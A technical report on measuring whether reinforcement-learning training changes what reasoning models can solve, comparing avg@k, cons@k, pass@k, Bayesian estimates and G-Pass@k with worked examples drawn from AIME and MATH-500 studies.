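In one training run by Huang and colleagues, avg@12 on AIME 2025 fell from 64.5% to 54.4%, about ten standard deviations, while pass@12 fell from 81.7% to 80.0%, less than one. The drop in avg@12 was clearly larger than evaluation noise, but the change in pass@12 could be luck. They trained each configuration only once, so the eight seeds don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

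Noise also makes the top-scoring checkpoint (saved version of the model) look better than it is. Suppose a lab saves eight equally good checkpoints and reports the highest score. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the reported score will be about 1.4 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is 3.3 points, as for pass@12 on AIME 2024, it will be about 4.7 points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint again with new samples removes this bias.

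*Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026) reports results with n = k = 8, a common choice. Its method adds guidance from a stronger model to RLVR. Over three seeds, one version of the method had an avg@8 of 29.25% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and a pass@8 of 45.20% with a standard deviation of 1.81 points. Both scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so solving one more AIME problem at least once adds 1.1 points to pass@8. Pass@8 varied more than avg@8 in five of the six training variants compared.

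A second version of Chen and Pang's method also trains the stronger model. In one experiment, this raised avg@8 on AIME 2024 from 11.8% to 13.2% but lowered pass@8 from 24.4% to 20.0%. The drop is four fewer solved problems out of 90 (30 problems for each of three seeds). Chen and Pang describe the changes in pass@8 as mixed, and a stronger claim would be hard to support with eight samples.

Testing only at small k can also miss an effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models at k = 1, 5 and 10, and concluded that reinforcement learning had not reduced diversity. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points at k = 1 and by 0.2 points at k = 10. Yang later found that DeepScaleR first fell behind its starting model between k = 11 and k = 61. The two results are compatible because the first comparison stopped at k = 10.

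### Votes that stop too early

When only a few samples vote, the winning answer can differ from the one the model gives most often. Suppose a problem has two competing answers, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.55. A majority vote over a few samples is then right only slightly more often than a single sample. If the probability is 0.45 instead, the vote is right less often than a single sample.

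| Votes | Chance that the right answer wins, p = 0.55 | Chance that the right answer wins, p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| 65 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

Even with 65 samples, the result of a majority vote is uncertain. If an evaluator tests the p = 0.55 problem twice, with 65 new samples each time, the two majority votes will disagree about a third of the time. Raising the right answer's chance of winning to 99% takes more than 500 samples.

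The size of a gain therefore depends heavily on the number of votes. Suppose training raises p from 0.45 to 0.55. Average accuracy on the problem rises by 10 points, cons@5 by about 19 and cons@65 by about 58. With unlimited votes, the consensus score rises from 0 to 100%. A reader who compares cons@5 from one lab with cons@65 from another will learn little about which training method worked better.

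An even number of votes can end in a tie. With two possible answers and ties split evenly, an even k gives the correct answer the same chance of winning as the odd number just below it, so 64 votes are no better than 63. At p = 0.55, 64 votes tie about 7% of the time, and expected cons@64 is 0.79 if ties are split but 0.75 if they count as failures. On a benchmark with many close votes, an odd k makes the score depend less on the tie rule, though three or more answers can still tie.

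Drawing with replacement also distorts cons@k. If the right answer wins by 33 votes to 32, the plain vote gives a score of 1. Repeatedly resampling 65 votes from those 65 with replacement gives about 0.55, because the right answer loses many of the simulated votes. Over repeated evaluations of a problem with p = 0.55, this method averages about 0.72, while the true value is 0.79. It understates cons@65 when the right answer leads and overstates it when the right answer trails. As with pass@k, it is better to draw more than k samples and average the vote over subsets of k chosen without replacement.

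### More problems or more samples

An evaluator with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more problems and more samples per problem. For estimating the average score on similar problems in general, more problems are always better. With success rates spread as in the earlier example, the standard error from 4,800 answers is 7.3 points with 30 problems (160 answers each) and 2.3 points with 300 problems (16 each).

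Yang worked out the same trade-off for a paired difference in pass@k. The variance of the estimated difference is

(1/m) × (variance of the true differences between problems + average sampling variance within a problem)

More samples per problem reduce only the second term in the parentheses. More problems reduce the whole expression, because m divides both terms.

Yang simulated tests of DeepScaleR, based on its results at a limit of 16,000 tokens, to measure how often a test would detect that the trained model really falls behind its base model. This rate is called the test's power. At a strict significance threshold of 0.01, the power was 0.88 with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem, but 0.49 with 1,000 problems and 512 samples per problem. Both designs use about a million answers in total from the two models.

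Detecting smaller losses takes much larger tests. To reach a statistical power of 0.80 at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a test of ProRL at the same token limit would need 8,000 problems and about 4.1 million answers. A test of one of Yang's own GRPO models would need 32,000 problems and 16.4 million answers.

The simulations depend on success rates that Yang estimated from the same models, so the exact figures would differ in other settings. The unbiased estimate of pass@k also requires at least k samples per problem, so estimating pass@1,024 takes at least 1,024 samples for every problem. Yang advises first drawing enough samples per problem to cover the largest k of interest, then using the rest of the budget to add problems.

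The AIME has 30 problems a year, so collecting 4,000 would take more than 130 years of exams. Researchers have to combine sources, which brings in easier problems and some that the model may have seen in training. The choice of problems can also change which model scores higher. With the 16,000-token limit, DeepScaleR visibly fell behind its base model at k = 27 on Yang's first 1,000 problems, but stayed ahead at every k up to 64 on 500 new ones.

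### Bayesian estimates

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing both pass@k and the plain average with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible success rate is before any testing, and updates it with the results. Their default prior treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c correct answers in n samples, the estimate for a problem is

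e = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. For the problem with three correct samples out of eight, the estimate is 4/10, or 0.4, instead of 0.375. The benchmark score is the mean of e over the problems, and its uncertainty is

σ = (1/m) × √(sum over problems of e(1 − e)/(n + 3))

The Bayesian method ranks models in the same order as avg@k when each model has the same number of samples, but it estimates uncertainty differently. If a model gets all eight samples right on all 30 problems, the usual calculation gives 100% with a standard error of zero, which is too confident. The Bayesian calculation gives 90%, with an uncertainty of 1.7 points.

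If the model in that example really does solve every problem, the 90% estimate is too low by about six times the stated uncertainty. The prior treats all success rates as equally likely, which describes AIME poorly because many models solve some problems nearly always and others almost never. The prior pulls estimates toward 50%, so it also makes gains look smaller. With eight samples, a true gain of 25 points appears as 20 points on average. With 64 samples, the measured gain is only about 3% smaller than the true gain.

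To compare two models, Hariri and colleagues divide the difference between their scores by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). A result of 1.645 means 95% confidence that the model with the higher score is really better on those problems. They also give a simpler rule, which is to declare no winner when the two models' intervals overlap. This rule is much stricter, because if both models have the same uncertainty, their 95% intervals separate only when the result reaches about 2.8.

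In a simulation of models with known success rates, two had true averages of 60.8% and 62.13% on 30 problems. With 80 samples per problem, the better one came out ahead 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence took about 199 samples per problem, and 97.5% took about 285. A one-point gain on AIME from 16 samples per problem is therefore far from enough evidence that the trained model is better, even on the same 30 problems.

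With 80 samples per problem, the method could separate 20 real models into only 11 ranks on AIME 2025 and 13 on AIME 2024, so some models shared a rank.

Hariri and colleagues also argue that pass@k gives less stable rankings. Among 11 models on one competition, the ranking by average accuracy settled after about 44 samples per problem, compared with about 70 for the best pass@k score they tried. On another competition, the rankings settled after 27 and 49 samples. However, they counted a ranking as settled when it matched the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 samples. This treats pass@k as an estimate of average accuracy, but its supporters use it to measure something else.

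Hariri and colleagues add that pass@k has no simple formula for its uncertainty, so evaluators must resample repeatedly. Yang's method partly solves this problem because it needs simulation only to cover all values of k at once.

The Bayesian method can also start from earlier results instead of an even prior. Hariri and colleagues suggest using results from an older version of the model or, for a fine-tuned model, from its base model. In simulations, a few earlier results per problem improved rankings when there were few new samples. With 16 per problem, the old data outweighed the new, and once there were more new samples, the rankings were worse than with no earlier results.

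Using the base model's results as a prior for the trained model is risky when measuring what reinforcement learning has changed. Suppose the base model solves a problem in 4 of 16 samples and the trained model solves it in 12 of 16. With a uniform prior, the estimated success rates are 28% and 72%, a gain of 44 points. If the evaluator instead uses the base model's 16 results as the prior for the trained model, the trained model's estimate drops to 50%, which halves the gain to 22 points.

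## What the three scores show when read together

The differences between the three scores can be as useful as the scores themselves. Cons@k minus avg@k shows how much voting improves on a single answer. Pass@k minus cons@k shows how much more could be gained by always choosing a correct sample when there is one. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of models that work out which person or thing a name in a text refers to, calls this second gap the headroom left by voting. Both subtractions require scores from the same samples at the same k.

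*Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) drew 32 samples per problem from six reasoning models. The table gives the paper's averages over the six models, with gaps in percentage points.

| Benchmarks | Single answer | cons@32 | pass@32 | Voting adds | A perfect picker could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% | 14.3 | 8.1 |
| AMC23 and MATH-500 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 2.7 | 2.6 |

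Real methods for picking an answer may capture very little of the headroom. Park and colleagues' own method stops samples that contain many hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "perhaps," and takes a vote among the rest. It cut total compute by 29% but changed the outcome on only 20 of 3,600 model-problem pairs, improving 12 and worsening 8. Some of the headroom also isn't real, because pass@k counts lucky guesses, as the Minerva experiments showed.

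Two models with the same average can gain different amounts from voting. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models that each scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for one and 7 for the other, and the model that gained more had twice as much variety among its correct answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting lowered the score of every model tested.

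It also helps to compare the trained model's average with the base model's consensus score. If the average is lower, a user could have done better by taking a majority vote over the base model's answers, though this takes more compute. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on MATH-500 after training was higher than its maj@64 before training, which was 66.4%.

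### Six patterns of change

The table covers the main ways the scores can change between a base model and a trained one. Each pattern has an obvious explanation and at least one possible alternative.

| Change | What it suggests | What else could cause it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| avg, cons and pass all up | The model solves more problems, and solves them more reliably | More answers finish or parse; the starting score was too low; the model saw the problems in training | Compare the share of readable answers; repeat the test on problems newer than the model |
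| avg and cons up, pass flat or down | The model more often gives correct answers it could already find | Pass@k had little room to rise; the base model made more lucky guesses; the benchmark has too few problems | List the problems gained and lost; read the reasoning behind rare correct answers; add problems |
| avg up alone | The model is more reliable on problems where the correct answer already won the vote | Answers that the vote used to ignore as unreadable now parse | Compare success rates problem by problem; recompute the average over readable answers |
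| avg up, cons down | Correct answers are more common overall but have lost the lead on some problems | A few close votes changed by chance; the two scores for consensus use different voting rules | Draw new samples where the winner changed; apply one voting rule to both models |
| avg down, cons up | The correct answer leads on more problems, perhaps because wrong answers are more scattered | More samples hit the token limit and drop out of the vote; the temperature was higher | Compare truncation rates; count missing answers as votes for a wrong answer; match the temperatures |
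| pass up alone | The model now finds rare solutions to problems it used to fail | More varied guesses; a single lucky sample | Draw many more samples; read the reasoning |

The pattern in the second row is behind the debate over sharpening, and it can appear on one exam but not another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) drew 1,024 samples per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base and from a version trained on math. Training roughly doubled pass@1 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. But the number of problems solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Across both exams, each model solved 50 of the 60 problems at least once. A lab that ran only one exam could have reported that training narrowed or widened the range of problems the model can solve, depending on the exam.

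*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a similar split with 32 samples. Its three trained models beat the base model at small k on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. At k = 32, the base model caught up only on AIME 2026, where it solved 11 problems and the trained models solved 11, 9 and 8.

The pattern can also depend on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) fine-tuned a partly pretrained model on worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised pass@1 on GSM8K but lowered pass@32. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised both.

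Comparing two trained models without their common starting point can be misleading. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath (2026) found that GRPO had a higher pass@1 than another training method, RFT, on hard MATH-500 problems. But RFT had made the starting model significantly worse at these problems, while GRPO had not significantly changed it, so GRPO's lead reflected a smaller loss. Rath also found that pass@k can miss a loss of variety. On GSM8K, the GRPO model's correct solutions varied 15% less in their wording, yet neither method was consistently ahead on pass@8 and pass@32.

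A rise in both average accuracy and pass@k does not necessarily mean that a model can solve more problems. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, concluded from such a rise that their training method, which gives extra weight to rare correct samples, expanded what the model can solve. With Qwen3-8B-Base and 32 samples per problem, the method solved four more problems than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on AIME 2024, one more on AIME 2025 and two more on AIME 2026. But they reported the best checkpoint for every method and used AIME 2024 for validation, so the largest gain was on the exam where selection was most likely to inflate scores.

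Greater reliability could also explain those gains, because 32 samples are too few to reveal most problems the original model solves only rarely. Gan and colleagues did not report consensus scores, which would have helped show whether the new correct answers were common enough to win a vote.

### DAPO and FIPO

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is one of the few papers to plot all three scores over a whole training run. Its method lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise more than GRPO does, and skips problems whose samples are all correct or all wrong. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's avg@32 on AIME 2024 from near zero to 50%.

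The paper's breakdown of that gain uses only avg@32. Giving unlikely tokens more room to gain probability raised the average from 36% to 38%, while skipping the uninformative problems raised it from 42% to 50%. The first change was meant to keep the model's samples varied, so its effect on pass@32 or cons@32 could have been much larger than the two-point gain in the average.

*FIPO* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares DAPO with a modified version, also called FIPO, on all three scores. DAPO gives every token in a sample the same credit for the final result. FIPO gives a token up to 20% more weight if training has made the text after it, mainly the next few dozen tokens, more likely. Both models started from Qwen2.5-32B and trained on the same problems.

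| Score | DAPO, AIME 2024 | FIPO, AIME 2024 | DAPO, AIME 2025 | FIPO, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avg@32 | 50% | 56% | 38% | 43% |
| cons@32 | 60% (18 problems) | 73% (22) | 47% (14) | 50% (15) |
| pass@32 | 80% (24) | 83% (25) | 63% (19) | 67% (20) |

The problem counts are inferred from the paper's percentages, which are rounded to whole numbers. Only 31 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 match a whole number of problems out of 30 once rounded. All eight consensus and pass scores are among those 31. That would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the scores almost certainly count whole problems.

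FIPO is ahead on every score. Ma and colleagues conclude that FIPO mainly made the model more reliable, and describe the improvement in pass@32 as "more modest, particularly on AIME 2025." They suggest that reinforcement learning without outside knowledge mostly improves how a model uses its existing knowledge.

The table gives some support to the claim about reliability. Suppose FIPO solved the same 24 problems as DAPO on AIME 2024, plus one more. Solving the extra problem every time would add 3.3 points to the average, so at least 2.7 of the 6 points would have to come from problems that both models could solve. On AIME 2025, the minimum is 1.7 of the 5 points.

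The rest of their interpretation has weaker support. Pass@32 rose by one problem on each exam, so the improvement was no smaller on AIME 2025. Consensus did improve less there, rising by one problem compared with four on AIME 2024. The gap between the two scores, which is the number of problems a perfect picker could add to voting, fell from six to three on AIME 2024 and stayed at five on AIME 2025.

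Even the four-problem gain in consensus could be luck. In the most favorable case, FIPO's majority answer was correct on four problems where DAPO's was wrong, and the reverse never happened. If each difference were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same one 12.5% of the time. If FIPO instead gained six problems and lost two, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time. The gains in average accuracy are less likely to be luck, since they are more than twice their standard error from sampling. For pass@32, one correct answer among a model's 960 samples could account for the whole gain on an exam.

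The comparison also can't show whether reinforcement learning expanded what the base model could solve, because the table only has scores for two trained models. Even with base-model scores, 32 samples per problem might be too few, since in the earlier experiments by Yue and colleagues, the base model overtook a DAPO-trained model only at larger k.

Answer length and mini-batch size could also affect the comparison. FIPO's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for DAPO, so 32 FIPO samples used roughly as many tokens as 80 DAPO samples. With 80 samples, DAPO might well solve the one additional problem that separates the models on each exam. Ma and colleagues also used a larger mini-batch (the group of samples used for each update) than the standard DAPO recipe, because it made training more stable. If they didn't make the same change for their DAPO baseline, some of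 FIPO's gain may have come from the larger mini-batch.

### A comparison with repeated training runs

Wilson and colleagues also report all three scores in their comparison of true-answer and majority-vote rewards. They ran the training twice with each reward. The table shows the results on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems after ten training steps, with 64 samples per problem.

| Training run | Average accuracy | cons@64 | pass@64 |
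|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, run A | 32.5% | 54.5% | 85.8% |
| Majority vote, run B | 31.4% | 53.7% | 86.6% |
| True answer, run A | 34.8% | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| True answer, run B | 33.9% | 59.5% | 86.6% |

On average, the true-answer runs scored 2.4 points higher on average accuracy and 4.9 points higher on consensus, but 0.7 points lower on pass@64, or about one problem. Those two runs differed from each other by three problems on pass@64, so there is no sign that either reward let the model solve more problems.

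This looks like the second pattern in the table of changes. Training on true answers seems to have helped correct answers win the vote on problems that both versions could already solve. A perfect picker could beat voting by about 32 points with the models trained on votes, but by only 26 with the models trained on true answers.

Both true-answer runs beat both vote runs in both average accuracy and consensus. With two runs of each kind, that ordering would occur one time in six even if the reward made no difference, and Wilson and colleagues caution that the advantage at this stage is comparable to the variation between runs. One run per reward would not have been enough to measure that variation.

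### From any correct answer to all correct

Pass@k requires only one correct sample. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced a more general score, G-Pass@k, which requires a chosen share τ (tau) of the k samples to be correct. The required number, h, is τk rounded up. If c of a problem's n samples are correct, its score is

G-Pass@k = Σ C(c, j) · C(n−c, k−j) / C(n, k), summed over j from h to k

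Each term is the chance that a random set of k samples contains exactly j correct ones. When τ is small enough that h = 1, the score equals pass@k. When τ = 1, every sample must be correct, so the formula reduces to C(c, k)/C(n, k).

The problem from the start of the report has three correct samples out of eight. With k = 4, there are 70 possible sets of four samples, of which 65 have at least one correct answer, 35 have at least two, five have at least three, and none has four. G-Pass@4 is therefore 0.929, 0.5, 0.071 and 0 as the required number of correct samples rises from one to four.

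The mean of these four scores is 0.375, which is the problem's avg@4. In general, avg@k is the average of G-Pass@k over every requirement from one correct sample to k. The strict-majority version of cons@k is a special case of G-Pass@k. Here it requires at least three correct samples out of four, and its score is 0.071. Plurality consensus is not a special case, because it also depends on whether the wrong answers agree.

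G-Pass@k can separate models that have the same average, such as Model A from earlier, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, and Model B, which solves each problem half the time.

| Correct samples required, out of 8 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 50% | 63.7% |
| 6 | 50% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.4% |

Training that only made a model more reliable would raise the scores at the bottom of such a table much more than pass@k at the top. If it also eliminated some rare solutions, pass@k would fall while the all-correct score rose.

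Liu and colleagues tested models with 48 samples per problem and k = 16. On LiveMathBench, their collection of competition and exam problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6% when at least half of the 16 samples had to be correct and 69.5% when all 16 did. On a set of AIME 2024 problems, the same change lowered o1-mini's score from 62.2% to 15.6% and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's from 77.0% to 31.3%. These two models could usually solve many of the AIME problems but could not solve most of them every time.

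Liu and colleagues summarize reliability in one number, mG-Pass@k, which averages G-Pass@k over the requirements above half. With k = 8, it is 50% for Model A and about 14% for Model B. Reports should state k with any such score, because getting every sample right becomes harder as k grows. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets 4 out of 4 samples right 81% of the time, but 16 out of 16 only 44% of the time.

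### Near the ceiling

When a model almost always answers correctly, avg@k, cons@k and pass@k converge. Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026), now archived, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on April 16, 2026, with 98.13%, followed by GPT 5.2 and Muse Spark with 96.88% each. If 98.13% is the average over a set of samples, pass@k on those samples can be at most 1.87 points higher. That is about half a problem on a 30-problem exam, so voting, or even always picking a correct answer when one was sampled, could raise the score very little.

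The ceiling can also make training look like sharpening. Suppose a model starts with the scores that Park and colleagues found on AMC23 and MATH-500, and training raises all three to 100%. Average accuracy rises by 6.2 points, consensus by 3.5 and pass@32 by only 0.9. No training method could have raised pass@32 further, but a reader might conclude from these gains that training mostly improved reliability and barely changed what the model could solve.

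The all-correct version of G-Pass@k can still separate strong models. If a model's errors are spread evenly over the problems, an average of 98.13% gives a 74% chance of getting all 16 samples right on a problem, compared with 60% for an average of 96.88%. If nearly all of the stronger model's errors fall on one problem out of 30, its all-correct score is close to 97%. These differences are larger than those between the averages, but they come from the same answers, so they don't make it more certain which model is better. To learn whether training lets strong models solve new problems, researchers need harder problems.

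### What a comparison should publish

Most of the checks described here are impossible with only a table of averages. A useful comparison of a base model and a trained model would publish:

- the number of correct samples on each problem, and the final answer of every sample
- the number of samples drawn (n) and the k for each score
- the voting rule, including how it treats ties and missing answers
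- the temperature and other sampling settings
- the token limit, and the share of samples that reached it
- intervals for the difference between the models on the same problems

The per-problem counts matter most because large changes can cancel out in an average. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked individual problems while models trained on their own votes. In one case, pass@1 stayed stable or rose slightly even though accuracy dropped permanently on 54% of MATH-500 problems.

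Counts can also expose mistakes in a table. In *MGE-PO* (2026), the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has an avg@32 of 6.9% and a pass@32 of 10.3% on AIME 2024, which implies that it solved only about three problems and got those right about two-thirds of the time. On AIME 2025, the same model has a lower average but a pass@32 of 28.7%. The AIME 2024 result may be real, or the 10.3% may be a misprint, in which case most of the reported 20-point gain in pass@32 from GRPO could disappear. Per-problem counts would show which explanation is correct.

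Some researchers already publish part of this information. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) sorts problems by whether both models, only the base model, only the trained model, or neither solved them. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) shows which problems from three years of AIME exams each of four models solved in 4,096 samples. With that many tries, uniform guessing would find the right three-digit answer 98% of the time, so a count of correct samples would be much more informative than a "solved" mark. The paper also examines how often the models reached correct answers through faulty reasoning.

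Publishing the final answers lets others change the voting rule or fix the grading without running the models again. Park and colleagues' MATH-500 scores changed substantially when they switched from exact text matching to a checker that recognizes equivalent expressions. The files need not be large, since two models with 32 samples on each of 30 problems produce only 1,920 final answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* page covers 1,734 competition items and lists the individual responses as released.

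Reports should give intervals for the difference between the two models, as Wilson and colleagues do in their MATH-500 results. For training on majority votes, the 95% interval for the gain was 22.3 to 25.2 points in average accuracy and 0.5 to 4.7 points in maj@64. The improvement in consensus was therefore probably real but could have been very small.
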